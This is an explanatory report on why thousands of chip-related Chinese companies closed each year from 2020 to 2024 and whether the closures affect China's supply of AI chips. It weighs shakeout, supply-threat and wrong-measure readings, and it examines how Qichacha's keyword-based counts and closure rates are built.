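# Company failures in China's semiconductor industry and the supply of domestic AI chips

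## How chip companies work in China, and the ways they close

China's semiconductor industry consists of the mainland companies that design, manufacture and package chips, and the firms that supply their machines and materials. China buys more chips than any other country, and in 2020 more than four fifths of them by value came from abroad. Its government has tried for over a decade to reduce that share. The effort is most urgent for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, because the United States restricts their sale to China. Thousands of Chinese companies with some registered connection to chips close every year. How much those closures affect the supply of AI chips depends on which part of the industry the companies belonged to and what closing meant in each case.

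### Who does what

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. A designer, also called a fabless firm, works out the circuit and sells the chip but owns no factory. HiSilicon, the chip arm of the telecoms company Huawei, designs the Ascend line of AI chips. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed, and the largest on the mainland is SMIC, in Shanghai. Memory makers usually design and manufacture their own chips, as CXMT in Hefei does with DRAM, the working memory of computers. Packaging firms such as JCET, in Jiangsu province, wire up and seal the finished silicon. Equipment makers supply the machines for this work. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by the research arm of the US Congress, ranks AMEC, which builds machines for etching circuits into silicon, among China's top producers.

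Starting a chip design company takes engineers, software licences and a place in a foundry's schedule, while starting a foundry takes billions of dollars in machines before it can sell a chip. China therefore has many design companies and very few foundries that can make advanced chips. When a design company closes, its products disappear and its foundry slots go to other customers, but the closure of an advanced foundry leaves every design company that relied on it needing another, which may not exist.

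An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this a few steps at a time, while an accelerator divides the work among thousands of small arithmetic units that run simultaneously. Making an accelerator requires a design, an advanced wafer, high-bandwidth memory and packaging.

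Engineers design a chip with specialised software, much of it American. A foundry then prints many copies of the design, called dies, onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The yield is the share of dies that work. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, is named in nanometres, and smaller numbers generally mean finer printing and more advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), "mature" nodes, usually 28 nanometres and larger, accounted for 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023, and China made about a third of the world's mature-node chips in 2024. This production helps only indirectly with AI chips, which need much finer nodes, such as the 7-nanometre node used for Huawei's recent Ascend models.

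High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM placed right beside the processor, because an accelerator can't work while it waits for data. Packaging mounts dies and memory stacks close together so that they behave as a single chip. It can also combine smaller processors into a bigger one. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, is two dies of the earlier 910B in one package. A shortage of any one of the four ingredients limits how many finished chips can be made.

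### Why so many companies entered

In 2014 the Chinese government set out to build every link of this chain at home. Its plans call for domestic production to meet 80% of the country's chip demand by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service puts announced state funding at over $150 billion. A second programme, Made in China 2025, aimed for 70% by 2025. Provinces and cities also invested. *Mapping China's Semiconductor Industry Using Graph Analytics and Public Data*, a blog post from about 2022 by the corporate-data company Sayari, found 8,129 companies with the word for semiconductor in their registration. About 13% of them had a government body among their owners, counting up to three layers of shareholding. The post also cites a Financial Times finding that the number of registered semiconductor firms had grown by 700% since 2010. During the global chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, prices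 rose, carmakers and electronics firms looked for any supplier that could deliver, and new chip companies became easy to pitch to investors.

US export controls gave Chinese buyers another reason to try local suppliers. A data-centre operator that cannot count on getting chips next year from Nvidia, the American market leader, may test a domestic chip even if it is worse. It is hard to say how much of the founding boom the controls explain. The 2014 plan came five years before the United States restricted Huawei. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that controls push China towards making its own technology, but points out that self-reliance was already a goal of Chinese policy.

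- **2019–2020.** The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which obliges suppliers to get a licence, and later added SMIC. In 2020 it extended the licence requirement to any factory in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.
- **October 2022.** Controls now covered the whole country. They took in Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their rules on machines.
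- **October 2023.** Nvidia had answered with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. The department rewrote its thresholds to catch them. It also extended licensing to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. US guidance that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) analysed in June 2026 kept that requirement in force.
- **December 2024.** High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging machines came under control, and 140 more Chinese or Chinese-linked entities went onto the Entity List.
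- **2025.** The department first required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next reduced chip for China, and by August had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In September it issued a rule extending the controls to firms at least half-owned by listed companies. The Federal Register (2025) records its suspension from November 2025, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports an extension of that suspension to 10 January 2027.
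- **December 2025–January 2026.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licence terms. One condition, in the text filed with the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American users.
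- **November 2026.** A new rule went after computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil now need a licence, unless a US company runs the data centre. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt.

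The November rule also formally repealed a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips that the scheme would have restricted reached data centres serving Chinese AI companies.

Shifts in US export controls are a business risk for Chinese chip designers. The ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips still stands, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes, but each licence for a lesser chip, and each server rented in Malaysia, can take a customer from a domestic supplier. Beijing, by contrast, has discouraged the use of Nvidia chips. In 2025 its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing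 has so far not retaliated against the newest US rule. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended a pause on export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chipmaking, while it waits to see how Washington enforces the rule.

### Two meanings of self-sufficiency

Figures for China's "self-sufficiency" in AI chips can measure one of two things. Market self-sufficiency is the share of China's demand for AI chips that Chinese suppliers meet. Supply independence is the ability to make those chips without foreign factories, machines, memory or software. A country can greatly increase one with little change in the other.

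Huawei's Ascend 910C is the standard example of a Chinese AI chip that contains foreign parts. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, opened several samples. The firm found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and components from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). When Huawei sells such a chip to a Chinese data centre, the whole sale counts towards market self-sufficiency but almost none of it counts towards supply independence.

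Huawei also cannot simply reorder the dies. TSMC told Bloomberg that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and that the die was no longer in production. Huawei had obtained its dies through other design firms, which placed the orders. The market researcher TrendForce reports that sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the stock at more than 2 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock would make about 1 million chips before any losses in packaging.

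SMIC can also make the Ascend die, which would make the chip less dependent on foreign suppliers but not independent of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by the hardware site TechPowerUp, concluded that TSMC had made the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C dies, and added that the chips also depend on Korean memory and on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The TechInsights teardowns date from 2025, so newer Ascend chips may have a different mix of parts. For those chips too, the home country of the company on the label is a poor guide to where the die, the memory or the machines came from.

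### How a company ends

A Chinese company legally ceases to exist when the registration authority removes it from the register, which may be years after it stopped operating. The process usually begins with dissolution, the formal decision or event that ends the business. China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), a translation of the law before its 2023 revision, lists the grounds for dissolution, which do not include inability to pay debts. Under that version, a company is dissolved when its term runs out, its shareholders vote to dissolve it, it merges or splits, the authorities revoke its licence or order it to close, or a court dissolves it.

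Liquidation comes next, except in a merger or split. A liquidation team sells the assets, pays wages, taxes and creditors, and applies for deregistration. If the assets will not cover the debts, the team has to take the case to a bankruptcy court. A company with no debts can skip most of this. Its shareholders sign a statement that the company owes nothing, wait out a public notice of at least 20 days, and deregister it. If the statement is false, the shareholders become liable for the debts.

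| Ending | Who sets it off | Unpaid debts? | What becomes of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deregistration | Its owners | None, if the owners told the truth | Leaves the register |
| Revocation | The authorities, often because it stopped filing or operating | Possible; any debts remain | Stays on the register but may not trade |
| Ordinary liquidation | Its owners, or another ground for dissolution | None at the end | Leaves the register |
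| Bankruptcy liquidation | The company, its liquidators or a creditor, through a court | Yes | Leaves the register; creditors share what is left |
| Court reorganisation | The company, a creditor or a large shareholder, through a court | Yes; creditors take a cut or wait | Survives, often under new owners |
| Merger | The merging companies | Pass to the surviving company | An absorbed company leaves the register; its work may go on |
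| Dormancy | Nobody | Unknown | Stays on the register, inactive |

Of the ways a company can close, only the two bankruptcy procedures presuppose financial distress, and one of them, reorganisation, is meant to keep the company alive. A chipmaker in court reorganisation can go on producing while creditors vote on a plan, and if the plan succeeds, the company never appears among the deregistrations. China is now revising its bankruptcy law, which dates from 2007. Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026) reports that legislators took up a second draft in August 2026, with a new section on talks between the parties before reorganisation begins. An Ranran's *企业破产法修订草案将二审，拟继续完善重整与跨国破产制度* (2026) adds that courts could halt seizures of a debtor's property while still deciding whether to accept the case. A chip factory's machines are worth most in place and running,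 so halting seizures could allow the factory to be sold as a going concern rather than for parts.

Dormant companies can stay on the register long after their business has failed. Many owners walk away after losing a licence, leaving a company that exists only on paper. Since mid-2024 the Company Law has let the authorities remove such companies, in order to clean up the register, according to Mondaq's *China Newsletter*. Liu's *How forced deregistration impacts civil proceedings* describes the procedure. If a company has not applied to deregister more than three years after its licence was revoked, it was ordered to close or it dissolved, the authority publishes a notice of at least 60 days and can strike the company off if nobody objects. The removal date is therefore a poor guide to when the business failed. A chip company struck off under this rule in 2026, for example, lost its licence,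 was ordered to close or dissolved in 2023 or earlier.

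## Three readings of the closures

Qichacha, a Chinese company that sells data from the business register, counted about 10,900 closures of chip-related companies in 2023, up from 5,746 in 2022, according to TMTPost's *Over 10,000 Chinese Chip Companies Closed in YTD* (2023). TrendForce's *Over 14,000 Chinese Chip Firms Reportedly Shut down in 2024* (2024) gives a total of 14,648 for 2024 up to 5 December. Some industry observers take such figures as a sign that the industry is shedding its weakest firms. Others see a national project in trouble. A third possibility is that the closures have very little to do with AI chips.

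### A normal shakeout

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, the firm that found foreign parts in Huawei's Ascend chips, makes the clearest case that the bad news about China's chip companies doesn't mean the industry is in trouble. *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* responds to almost 11,000 closures in 2023, the bankruptcy of Shanghai Wusheng Semiconductor, and the withdrawal of planned stock listings by 23 other companies.

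In *China's IC Market Flooding*, Hutcheson argues that China usually doesn't try to pick winners. It puts far more money into a market than the market can absorb, thousands of companies enter, and few ever earn enough to survive. "Profitability is the market's weed killer", he writes, and he thinks China uses it well. He says the same thing happened in smartphones in the 2010s, when a crowded market ended up with a few giants. He extends the pattern to electric cars, solar panels, home appliances and shipbuilding, and adds that the Chinese winners often compete fiercely abroad. If he is right, the number of chip producers should fall while their total output rises, which economists call a shakeout, and a few much stronger companies should emerge.

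The argument holds only if the companies that closed were weak. DIGITIMES examined the roughly 10,000 closures of 2021 and 2022 and attributed them mainly to the global chip downturn and the companies' inability to compete. US sanctions mattered much less, according to a summary by the news site Tom's Hardware. Many of the companies had been founded with subsidies or speculative money to design commodity chips, and they had too few managers who knew the business. The private equity firm Ding Xing Quantum saw the price of a typical chip design company rise from 200–300 million yuan when the firm began investing to 1–2 billion yuan for a start-up in 2019. When demand for chips fell, companies without distinctive products failed.

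Chinese executives give a similar account of the makers of chip machinery. In Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (November 2026), Wang Zhiyue, a trade association official, says dozens of companies develop near-identical machines for every step of production. Even lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon and the hardest step to enter, has around 10 developers. Wu Kai, who helps run an industry exhibition, calls the crowding normal for a young industry that needed many entrants to break a foreign monopoly. Yin Zhiyao, the chairman of AMEC, thinks consolidation is inevitable. He has an interest in that outcome because AMEC is one of the buyers and took control of a smaller firm in May 2026.

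It is unclear how long the reshuffle will last. The Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, cited by TrendForce, wrote in late 2024 that it might take about two years, which would mean it ends around now. Wang expects another three to five years of "growing pain" for the equipment makers, with the top three companies in each product category pulling ahead of the rest.

People who accept the shakeout reading don't all agree on whether the market or the government decides which firms survive. Hutcheson says the market does. The Wire China (2024) describes Beijing removing bad actors and concentrating its resources on well-established firms. Caixin's *Chip Foundries Kick Off State-Backed Consolidation Drive* (2025) also reports that the government is using mergers to build national champions, starting with restructurings at SMIC and Hua Hong, the two biggest mainland foundries. If the government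 decides, a company that would otherwise fail for lack of profit may survive because a ministry or a city wants it to, so the survivors are not necessarily the best firms.

Some of Hutcheson's evidence is thin. He offers China's chip stocks as "one proof", because they had begun to outperform those of other regions after lagging behind. But share prices can rise because investors hope for subsidies or are enthusiastic about AI, and listed companies have already outlasted most of their rivals. His account of Japan also counts against his argument. He writes that over-subsidised Japanese DRAM makers wiped out most American and European production in the 1980s, and that falling prices then ruined the Japanese makers in the 1990s.

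The smartphone comparison may also carry over only partly to AI chips. A phone brand that outlived its rivals could buy more screens and processors on the open market. A surviving AI chip designer may take over its rivals' places in SMIC's schedule, which is a benefit if its chips are better, but the total number of advanced wafers stays the same. Hutcheson's evidence of a glut comes from mature-node chips, for which he estimates China could meet almost all of demand. He could be right about the industry as a whole even if AI chips remain scarce.

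### A threat to supply

In September 2022, Cao's *record number of Chinese chip firms going out of business*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that 3,470 chip-related companies had deregistered between January and August, more than in all of 2021. It took this as a sign that the drive for self-sufficiency was faltering. Global Finance's *China: Chips Fall Out* called the closures a further setback to Beijing's ambitions, but said they might also be thinning out an industry that had grown too large. When the 2023 figures came out, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip-related companies shutting down with record speed* interpreted them as a sign of growing difficulty in chip design, manufacturing and equipment.

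A record number of closures does not by itself show a threat to China's chip supply. Cao's article also reports that China added 47,400 chip-related companies in 2021, about 14 for every one that closed that year. A better argument for the threat reading concerns money and engineers. Together, the people quoted on the closures make this argument, though none of them sets out every step. Easy funding draws in companies that can't succeed, and these use up capital and skilled people. Their failures frighten investors, so companies with good products can't raise money either, and some of the chips China was counting on never get made.

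Chinese officials accepted the first step years ago. At a press conference in October 2020, a reporter asked the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, about unfinished chip projects. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, complained of "three no's" companies that had entered the industry with no experience, no technology and no talent, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She said some regions were launching projects blindly and idle factories were wasting resources. The China Project's *Will government incentives make or break China’s semiconductor industry?* (2020) took her remarks as evidence that Beijing knew such projects could stall the whole chip effort. The immediate cause of her remarks was HSMC, a chip factory venture in Wuhan that had produced almost nothing since its founding in 2017. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs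 plague China's chipmaking ambitions* puts the cost of failed factories in the tens of billions of dollars.

The waste of engineers may matter more than the waste of money. Wei Shaojun, who heads the design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told a summit in Shenzhen in June 2026 that 87% of the country's roughly 3,900 chip design companies have fewer than 100 staff. According to National Business Daily, he also said that senior talent was in short supply but that there were basically enough junior and mid-level people. A large AI chip needs a large and experienced team. If the people who could lead such a team are running small companies that make similar commodity chips, the country has fewer good AI chip teams than it could have with the same engineers.

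Wei was already warning about this in late 2023. In South China Morning Post's *China chip design expert warns of losses due to industry overcrowding*, he blamed the "blind pursuit" of success for losses across much of the industry. His presentation showed that 42 of 108 listed design companies lost money in the first half of that year.

Several observers have described investors' retreat from the chip industry. Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote a book on the industry, told Global Finance that enthusiasm faded quickly after chip shares disappointed, some fraud came to light, and even prominent government-backed investment vehicles got into difficulty or went bankrupt. Zhong Lin, the founder of a chip design company in Fujian, wrote in 2022 that the wave of chip entrepreneurship had "come to an end" and that many start-ups would fail once funding dried up. According to TrendForce,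 support from both investors and local governments was weakening by the end of 2024, and design start-ups were finding it harder to hire good people and pay for research.

The last step in the argument, that nervous investors cause sound companies to fail, has the least evidence. Zhong tied the loss of funding to poor prospects of profit, which suggests that investors were still choosing between companies, as they are supposed to in a shakeout. But they may not be able to choose well. A company working on its first AI chip spends heavily for years before it sells anything. During that time it can look very like a company that will never have a product, and an investor who has just lost money on a company like that may refuse to fund either.

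Failing companies can also do harm by staying open. Caixin's *Local Losses Are a Price Worth Paying to Consolidate China's Chip Industry* (2025) describes how mergers break down when a buyer asks for a realistic price for an underperforming company and the officials who manage the state's stake hesitate to record a loss on a public asset. Tom's Hardware, citing a *Financial Times* report, describes the same disputes over price and control in the planning agency's push for large mergers. Meng's remedies in 2020 may have made this worse. She said that officials who backed a project would answer for any major losses, which gives them good reason not to declare one. The failing company then keeps its machines and staff. If this is common, the deregistration figures are alarming because China has too few chip closures, not too many as the headlines suggest.

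The industry's leaders seem to agree. In *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system*, Wang, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe a sector suffering from "small scale, dispersion, and weakness", in which companies weaken each other by making the same things. Wang co-founded SMIC, and his co-authors include Wei and the heads of China's leading makers of flash memory, chip machinery and design software. They count more than 100 developers of design software, about 3,600 design companies and over 180 makers of wafer-factory equipment, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). They recommend mergers to turn "everyone fighting for themselves" into a "team fight", in the translation by heise online's *Lithography systems*.

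These are bosses of large companies recommending that resources go to large companies. Even so, they complain, as Meng did, that too many firms entered. Their views are good evidence for the claim that China wasted money and talent, but they don't support the idea that closures in themselves reduce supply, since these bosses want fewer companies.

The threat reading leads to a clearly different prediction from Hutcheson's. If the threat reading is right, a wave of failures would reduce funding for capable AI chip designers as well as hopeless ones. Some designers with working products and willing customers would close or shrink, and no rival would be able to replace their chips.

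### The wrong measure

More than 14,000 chip-related companies closed in 2024, but China had only about 3,600 chip design companies, so most of those that closed must have been other kinds of company. TMTPost explains that the count includes any company with the keyword "chip" in its name, registered business scope or product names. The number of design companies rose in 2024, and TechNode (2025) reports that it rose again in 2025, by 7.6% to 3,901, while their combined revenue grew by almost 30%. China could still have lost a few important designers, but neither the rising total nor the closure figures would show this.

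The third reading is that very few companies could reduce the production of AI chips by closing. According to heise online, only SMIC and Huawei can make 7-nanometre-class chips in China, and they do it with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, at a low yield and with heavy subsidies. Analysts who forecast the supply of Chinese AI chips therefore base their estimates on wafers, dies and memory.

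SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's chip supply in 2025 from its stock of TSMC-made dies, which it expected to run out within nine months, and the number of wafers SMIC could supply. It conservatively put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month and calculated that at most 20,000 of these would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. SMIC would therefore stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. High-bandwidth memory would become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's summary of the analysis. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, also finds that memory is Huawei's current bottleneck. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even counting stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory as well as Chinese memory.

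Other analysts put the limit elsewhere. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), from Hutcheson's firm, TechInsights, considers whether more SMIC capacity and better packaging could make up for the export controls. Hsiao's *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (2026) puts the gap that matters in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced nodes. The way these analysts work suggests that company closures are the wrong thing to count, because each of them can discuss China's output of AI chips without knowing how many chip companies the country has. This is an inference; none of them says so outright.

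The inference is strong for the next few years. If memory limits output and an AI chip designer goes bankrupt, the memory it would have bought goes to another designer, and about as many AI chips get made as before. China is worse off only if the other designer's chips are worse, or if the bankrupt company had its own source of memory or wafers. Wei, whose warnings about crowding support the threat reading, made a similar distinction in his 2023 speech. When he discussed AI and supercomputers, he blamed tighter US controls for the difficulty of producing enough computing power.

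On this view, the yearly number of closures could double or halve without much effect on the supply of AI chips. Trouble at one memory maker, or a US rule that cut SMIC off from spare parts, could change that supply a great deal even in a year when hardly any companies closed.

The argument is weaker over a longer period, especially for supply independence. ASML's most advanced machines each contain more than 100,000 parts from around 5,000 suppliers, and Wang and colleagues want China to build its own equivalent. That would require many small, specialised companies that make lenses, lasers, valves and coatings. One of these suppliers could close today without reducing Huawei's chip supply, but its absence could still delay a Chinese lithography machine in 2030. The annual totals do not show how many such companies are among the thousands that close.

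### Where the readings part

Some of these readings are compatible. Someone could think that ordinary chip companies are going through a healthy shakeout and that this has no bearing on AI chips. The threat reading is harder to combine with the others because it requires the failures to reach companies that matter. The three readings differ on five questions.

1. **What do the counts measure?** Both the shakeout reading and the threat reading treat the closed companies as members of the chip industry. If most of them were traders, shops or companies that never operated, both lose their best-known statistic, and each would have to make its case from a smaller set of real chip firms.

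2. **Does exit select the better firms?** Hutcheson needs profit, or something that works like it, to decide who survives. If survival depends on a patient city government or on a merger that officials are willing to sign, good companies may close while bad ones carry on. A designer could also fail for reasons that have little to do with its chips, such as a lost place at a foundry.

3. **Did China lose production?** A factory that never made a chip takes none out of the supply when it closes, however much money went into it. The threat reading needs either cases in which working production stopped and nobody replaced it, or good evidence that the wasted money would otherwise have built something useful.

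4. **Can capable firms still raise money?** This is the most direct test between a shakeout and a threat. In a shakeout, money leaves the weak companies and moves to the strong ones. If the threat reading is right, it leaves both. The designers to watch are those with a working AI chip and real customers but no profit yet.

5. **What limits output?** If the answer is memory or advanced wafers, the failure of one designer among several changes whose name is on the chips more than how many there are. If China instead had wafers and memory to spare and too few good designs to use them on, each capable designer that closed would be a direct loss of AI chips.

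## What the closure counts measure

Most headlines about closures among Chinese chip companies are based on Qichacha's searches of the business register. Cao gives Qichacha's totals for 2020 and 2021, and Zou's *Over 5,700 Chip Companies Out of Business in China in 2022* (2023) gives the total for 2022. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from TMTPost and TrendForce. For 2025 and 2026, the source is a news flash, gmt8press' *By 2026, China has registered over 30,000 chip-related companies* (2026), which gives Qichacha's registration figures but no closure figures.

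| Year | Closures | New registrations | Registrations per closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,397 | 23,100 | 16.5 |
| 2021 | 3,420 | 47,400 | 13.9 |
| 2022 | 5,746 | about 60,000 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | about 10,900 (to 11 December) | 65,700 (to 11 December) | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 14,648 (to 5 December) | 52,401 (to 13 December) | 3.6 |
| 2025 | no total | 87,000 | – |
| 2026 | no total | 33,000 (to 26 May) | – |

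The 60,000 registrations for 2022 are an inference from TMTPost's statement that registrations grew by 9.5% in 2023.

Closures rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2024, but far more companies registered than closed in each of those years. In 2022, about ten companies registered for every one that closed, although Zou describes a "sharp decline in the number of Chinese chip enterprises" that year. The ratio of registrations to closures fell from 16.5 in 2020 to 3.6 in 2024. Closure figures for 2025 are missing, so it is unknown whether the ratio kept falling. With 87,000 registrations that year, about 24,000 closures would have kept it at its 2024 level.

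The counts also combine different kinds of closure. Zou and TMTPost both count deregistered companies together with companies whose licences the authorities revoked, and neither gives separate figures. A debt-free company that never traded and was deregistered by its owner counts the same as a chip designer that ran out of money halfway through its first chip. If Qichacha counts events rather than companies, a firm that lost its licence in one year and left the register in another could appear twice. Since mid-2024 the authorities have also been able to strike off long-defunct companies, which may have raised the 2024 total without any new failures.

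### What the keyword catches

Qichacha classes a company as chip-related if the word 芯片 (*xinpian*, "chip") appears in its name, products or business scope. The business scope, a list of activities that a company files with the registration authority, is the loosest of the three tests. A company can list chip sales or chip design there without having an engineer, a product or a customer.

Two new companies show how broadly the counts define a chip company. Securities Times's *云汉芯城等成立硅域芯章科技公司 含AI业务* covers a venture co-founded by an online distributor of electronic components. The venture's name contains 芯, the first character of the word for chip, but its listed business includes AI, software development and electronics sales. The other company, also covered by Securities Times, is a subsidiary of ZKTeco, which makes fingerprint readers and door-entry systems. The subsidiary's activities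 include chip design and chip sales. It may eventually design a chip, but a search for the word would already put it in the same category as HiSilicon, and if ZKTeco closed it, the count of chip-related closures would rise by one.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the category by type of business, so the share of traders, resellers and shell companies in it is unknown. Judging by local industry counts, though, it must be very large. According to gmt8press, about 30,000 chip-related companies registered in southern China in 2025, 34.5% of the national total for that year. An official of the semiconductor association in Shenzhen, the centre of the region's chip industry, told Shenzhen News in 2026 that the city had 778 integrated circuit companies in total. Shanghai has just over 1,200 and accounts for 30% of the national industry, according to the city's industry chief, quoted in *2026工博会“国芯展”首秀，上海集成电路产业规模保持强劲增长*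 (Zhang, 2026). If companies elsewhere were as big as Shanghai's on average, the country would have about 4,000. They are probably smaller, so the real number should be higher, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to match Qichacha's total of more than 410,000.

Investment records suggest the same thing. Li Panpan, of the chip news site ijiwei, cites a study by the consultancy iResearch that found 865 investment deals in Chinese semiconductor start-ups between 2014 and May 2022. In 2021 alone, 47,400 chip-related companies registered. Small deals often go unreported, and some real chip companies are funded by their founders or a parent company. But designing a chip is expensive, and with so few deals, most of these companies can't have been trying to do it.

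The total also changes enormously with the word searched.

| Search | Companies on the register | Registered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Chip" (Qichacha, May 2026) | over 410,000 | 87,000 |
| "Integrated circuit" (Qichacha, April 2026) | nearly 840,000 | 166,000 |
| "Semiconductor" (Tianyancha, April 2026) | 1.177 million | 231,000 |
| "Semiconductor" (Sayari, about 2022) | 8,129 | – |
| "Robot" (Qichacha, early 2026) | over 1 million | 275,000 |

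"Integrated circuit" is the technical name for a chip, yet gmt8press' *By 2026, our country has registered over 40,000 integrated circuit-related enterprises* (2026) reports about twice as many companies under that term. The figure from Tianyancha, a rival data service, appears in gmt8press' *AI "Super Cycle" drives performance realization wave!* (2026). That item credits Qichacha in its headline and Tianyancha in its text, which is a reason to treat the figures in all of these news flashes as rough.

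Tianyancha's total is about 145 times as large as Sayari's for the same word, a gap too large for four years of growth to explain. Tianyancha probably matched the word anywhere in a company's business scope while Sayari used a stricter test, though neither describes its method in enough detail to be sure. Even Sayari's list counts legal entities, including the packaging firm JCET and many of its subsidiaries, so a group that merged two subsidiaries would lower the count without changing its output.

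A keyword total mostly shows how many companies chose to put a word in their paperwork, which depends on fashion and subsidies as well as on the industry itself. The robot figure from gmt8press' *In 2025, the number of registered robot-related companies reached a record high* (2026) is an example, since few people would conclude from it that China has a million robot makers.

### From "chip-related" to "chip developers"

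Cao explains the keyword rule in her article, and TMTPost gives it in full, but other outlets tended to drop the qualification when they repeated the numbers. Hutcheson wrote that almost 11,000 "chip companies" closed in 2023. Liang's DIGITIMES article, *China chip sector sees 14,000 closures in 2024 amid industry reshuffle*, reports that 14,648 "chip companies" shut down in 2024, omitting both "related" and the cut-off date of 5 December. TrendForce uses "chip-related" in one sentence but elsewhere describes the companies as having gone "bankrupt or deregistered", although most of them probably never went through bankruptcy, which is a court procedure.

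Tom's Hardware, summarizing DIGITIMES, calls the roughly 10,000 companies that closed in 2021 and 2022 "chip developers". China never had that many chip design companies, and the industry's own census found only 3,451 in 2023. The closure figure is close to Qichacha's total for those two years, 9,166 chip-related companies. The article also joins two different series to describe the founding boom. It reports that the number of chip developers rose from 736 in 2015 to 1,780 in 2017, which is the right size for a count of design companies. It then gives 70,000 chip companies registered in 2020 and 2021, which matches Qichacha's keyword registrations for those years (70,500). Together, these figures wrongly suggest that China went from under 2,000 chip designers to "tens of thousands" in about four years and then lost 10,000 of them.

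The label affects which explanations seem reasonable. If 10,000 chip designers had closed, one would look for causes in export controls, access to foundry capacity and a shortage of experienced managers, as the article does. If most of the companies were small traders, a weak economy and the end of the 2021 chip shortage would explain many of the closures. Traders can make money by finding scarce parts during a shortage, but they have much less to do when supply recovers.

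### The closure rate

A count of closures can rise just because there are more companies that could close. Dividing closures by the number of companies on the register at the start of the year corrects for this. Zou gives a starting point of just over 170,000 chip-related companies in February 2023. The 10,900 closures of 2023 were therefore about 6.4% of the total. Adding the year's registrations and subtracting its closures gives the number at the start of 2024:

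170,000 + 65,700 − 10,900 = 224,800

The 14,648 closures in 2024 were 6.5% of that. So the number of closures rose by a third while the closure rate hardly changed. Both years' figures stop in early December, and scaling them up to full years raises both rates to about 7% and leaves them nearly equal.

The same arithmetic also works backwards from early 2023, although the results get less reliable with each step.

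| Year | Companies at the start of the year | Closures | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50,100 | 1,397 | 2.8% |
| 2021 | about 71,800 | 3,420 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | about 115,700 | 5,746 | 5.0% |
| 2023 | about 170,000 | about 10,900 | 6.4% |
| 2024 | about 224,800 | 14,648 | 6.5% |

Growth in the number of companies explains most of the rise in closures since 2020. The closure rate also more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, so these companies, or at least the newest of them, became more likely to close. On these figures, between 70% and 77% of the chip-related companies on the register in early 2023 had registered in the previous three years. New companies generally close more often than old ones, and a closure can take a year or two to reach the register, so a registration boom in 2021 and 2022 would raise the closure rate in 2023 and 2024 even if business conditions stayed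 the same. Testing this would require closure counts by year of registration, which Qichacha's published totals do not include.

The 6.5% closure rate also needs a baseline. If Chinese companies in general closed at about the same rate, the chip closures would need no special explanation. A similar keyword category, such as robot-related companies, would be an even better baseline because it would include the same mixture of manufacturers, traders and companies hoping to enter the industry.

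### Totals that do not add up

If Qichacha had used one definition throughout, its totals should agree with each other from year to year. They don't. Starting from the 224,800 companies at the beginning of 2024, and subtracting no closures at all after that year, the sum is:

224,800 + 52,401 − 14,648 + 87,000 + 33,000 ≈ 382,500

That should be the highest possible number for May 2026, yet gmt8press reports more than 410,000. Companies must also have closed in 2025 and 2026. If they closed at a rate of 6.5% a year, the expected total falls to about 357,000 and the gap grows to more than 50,000 companies.

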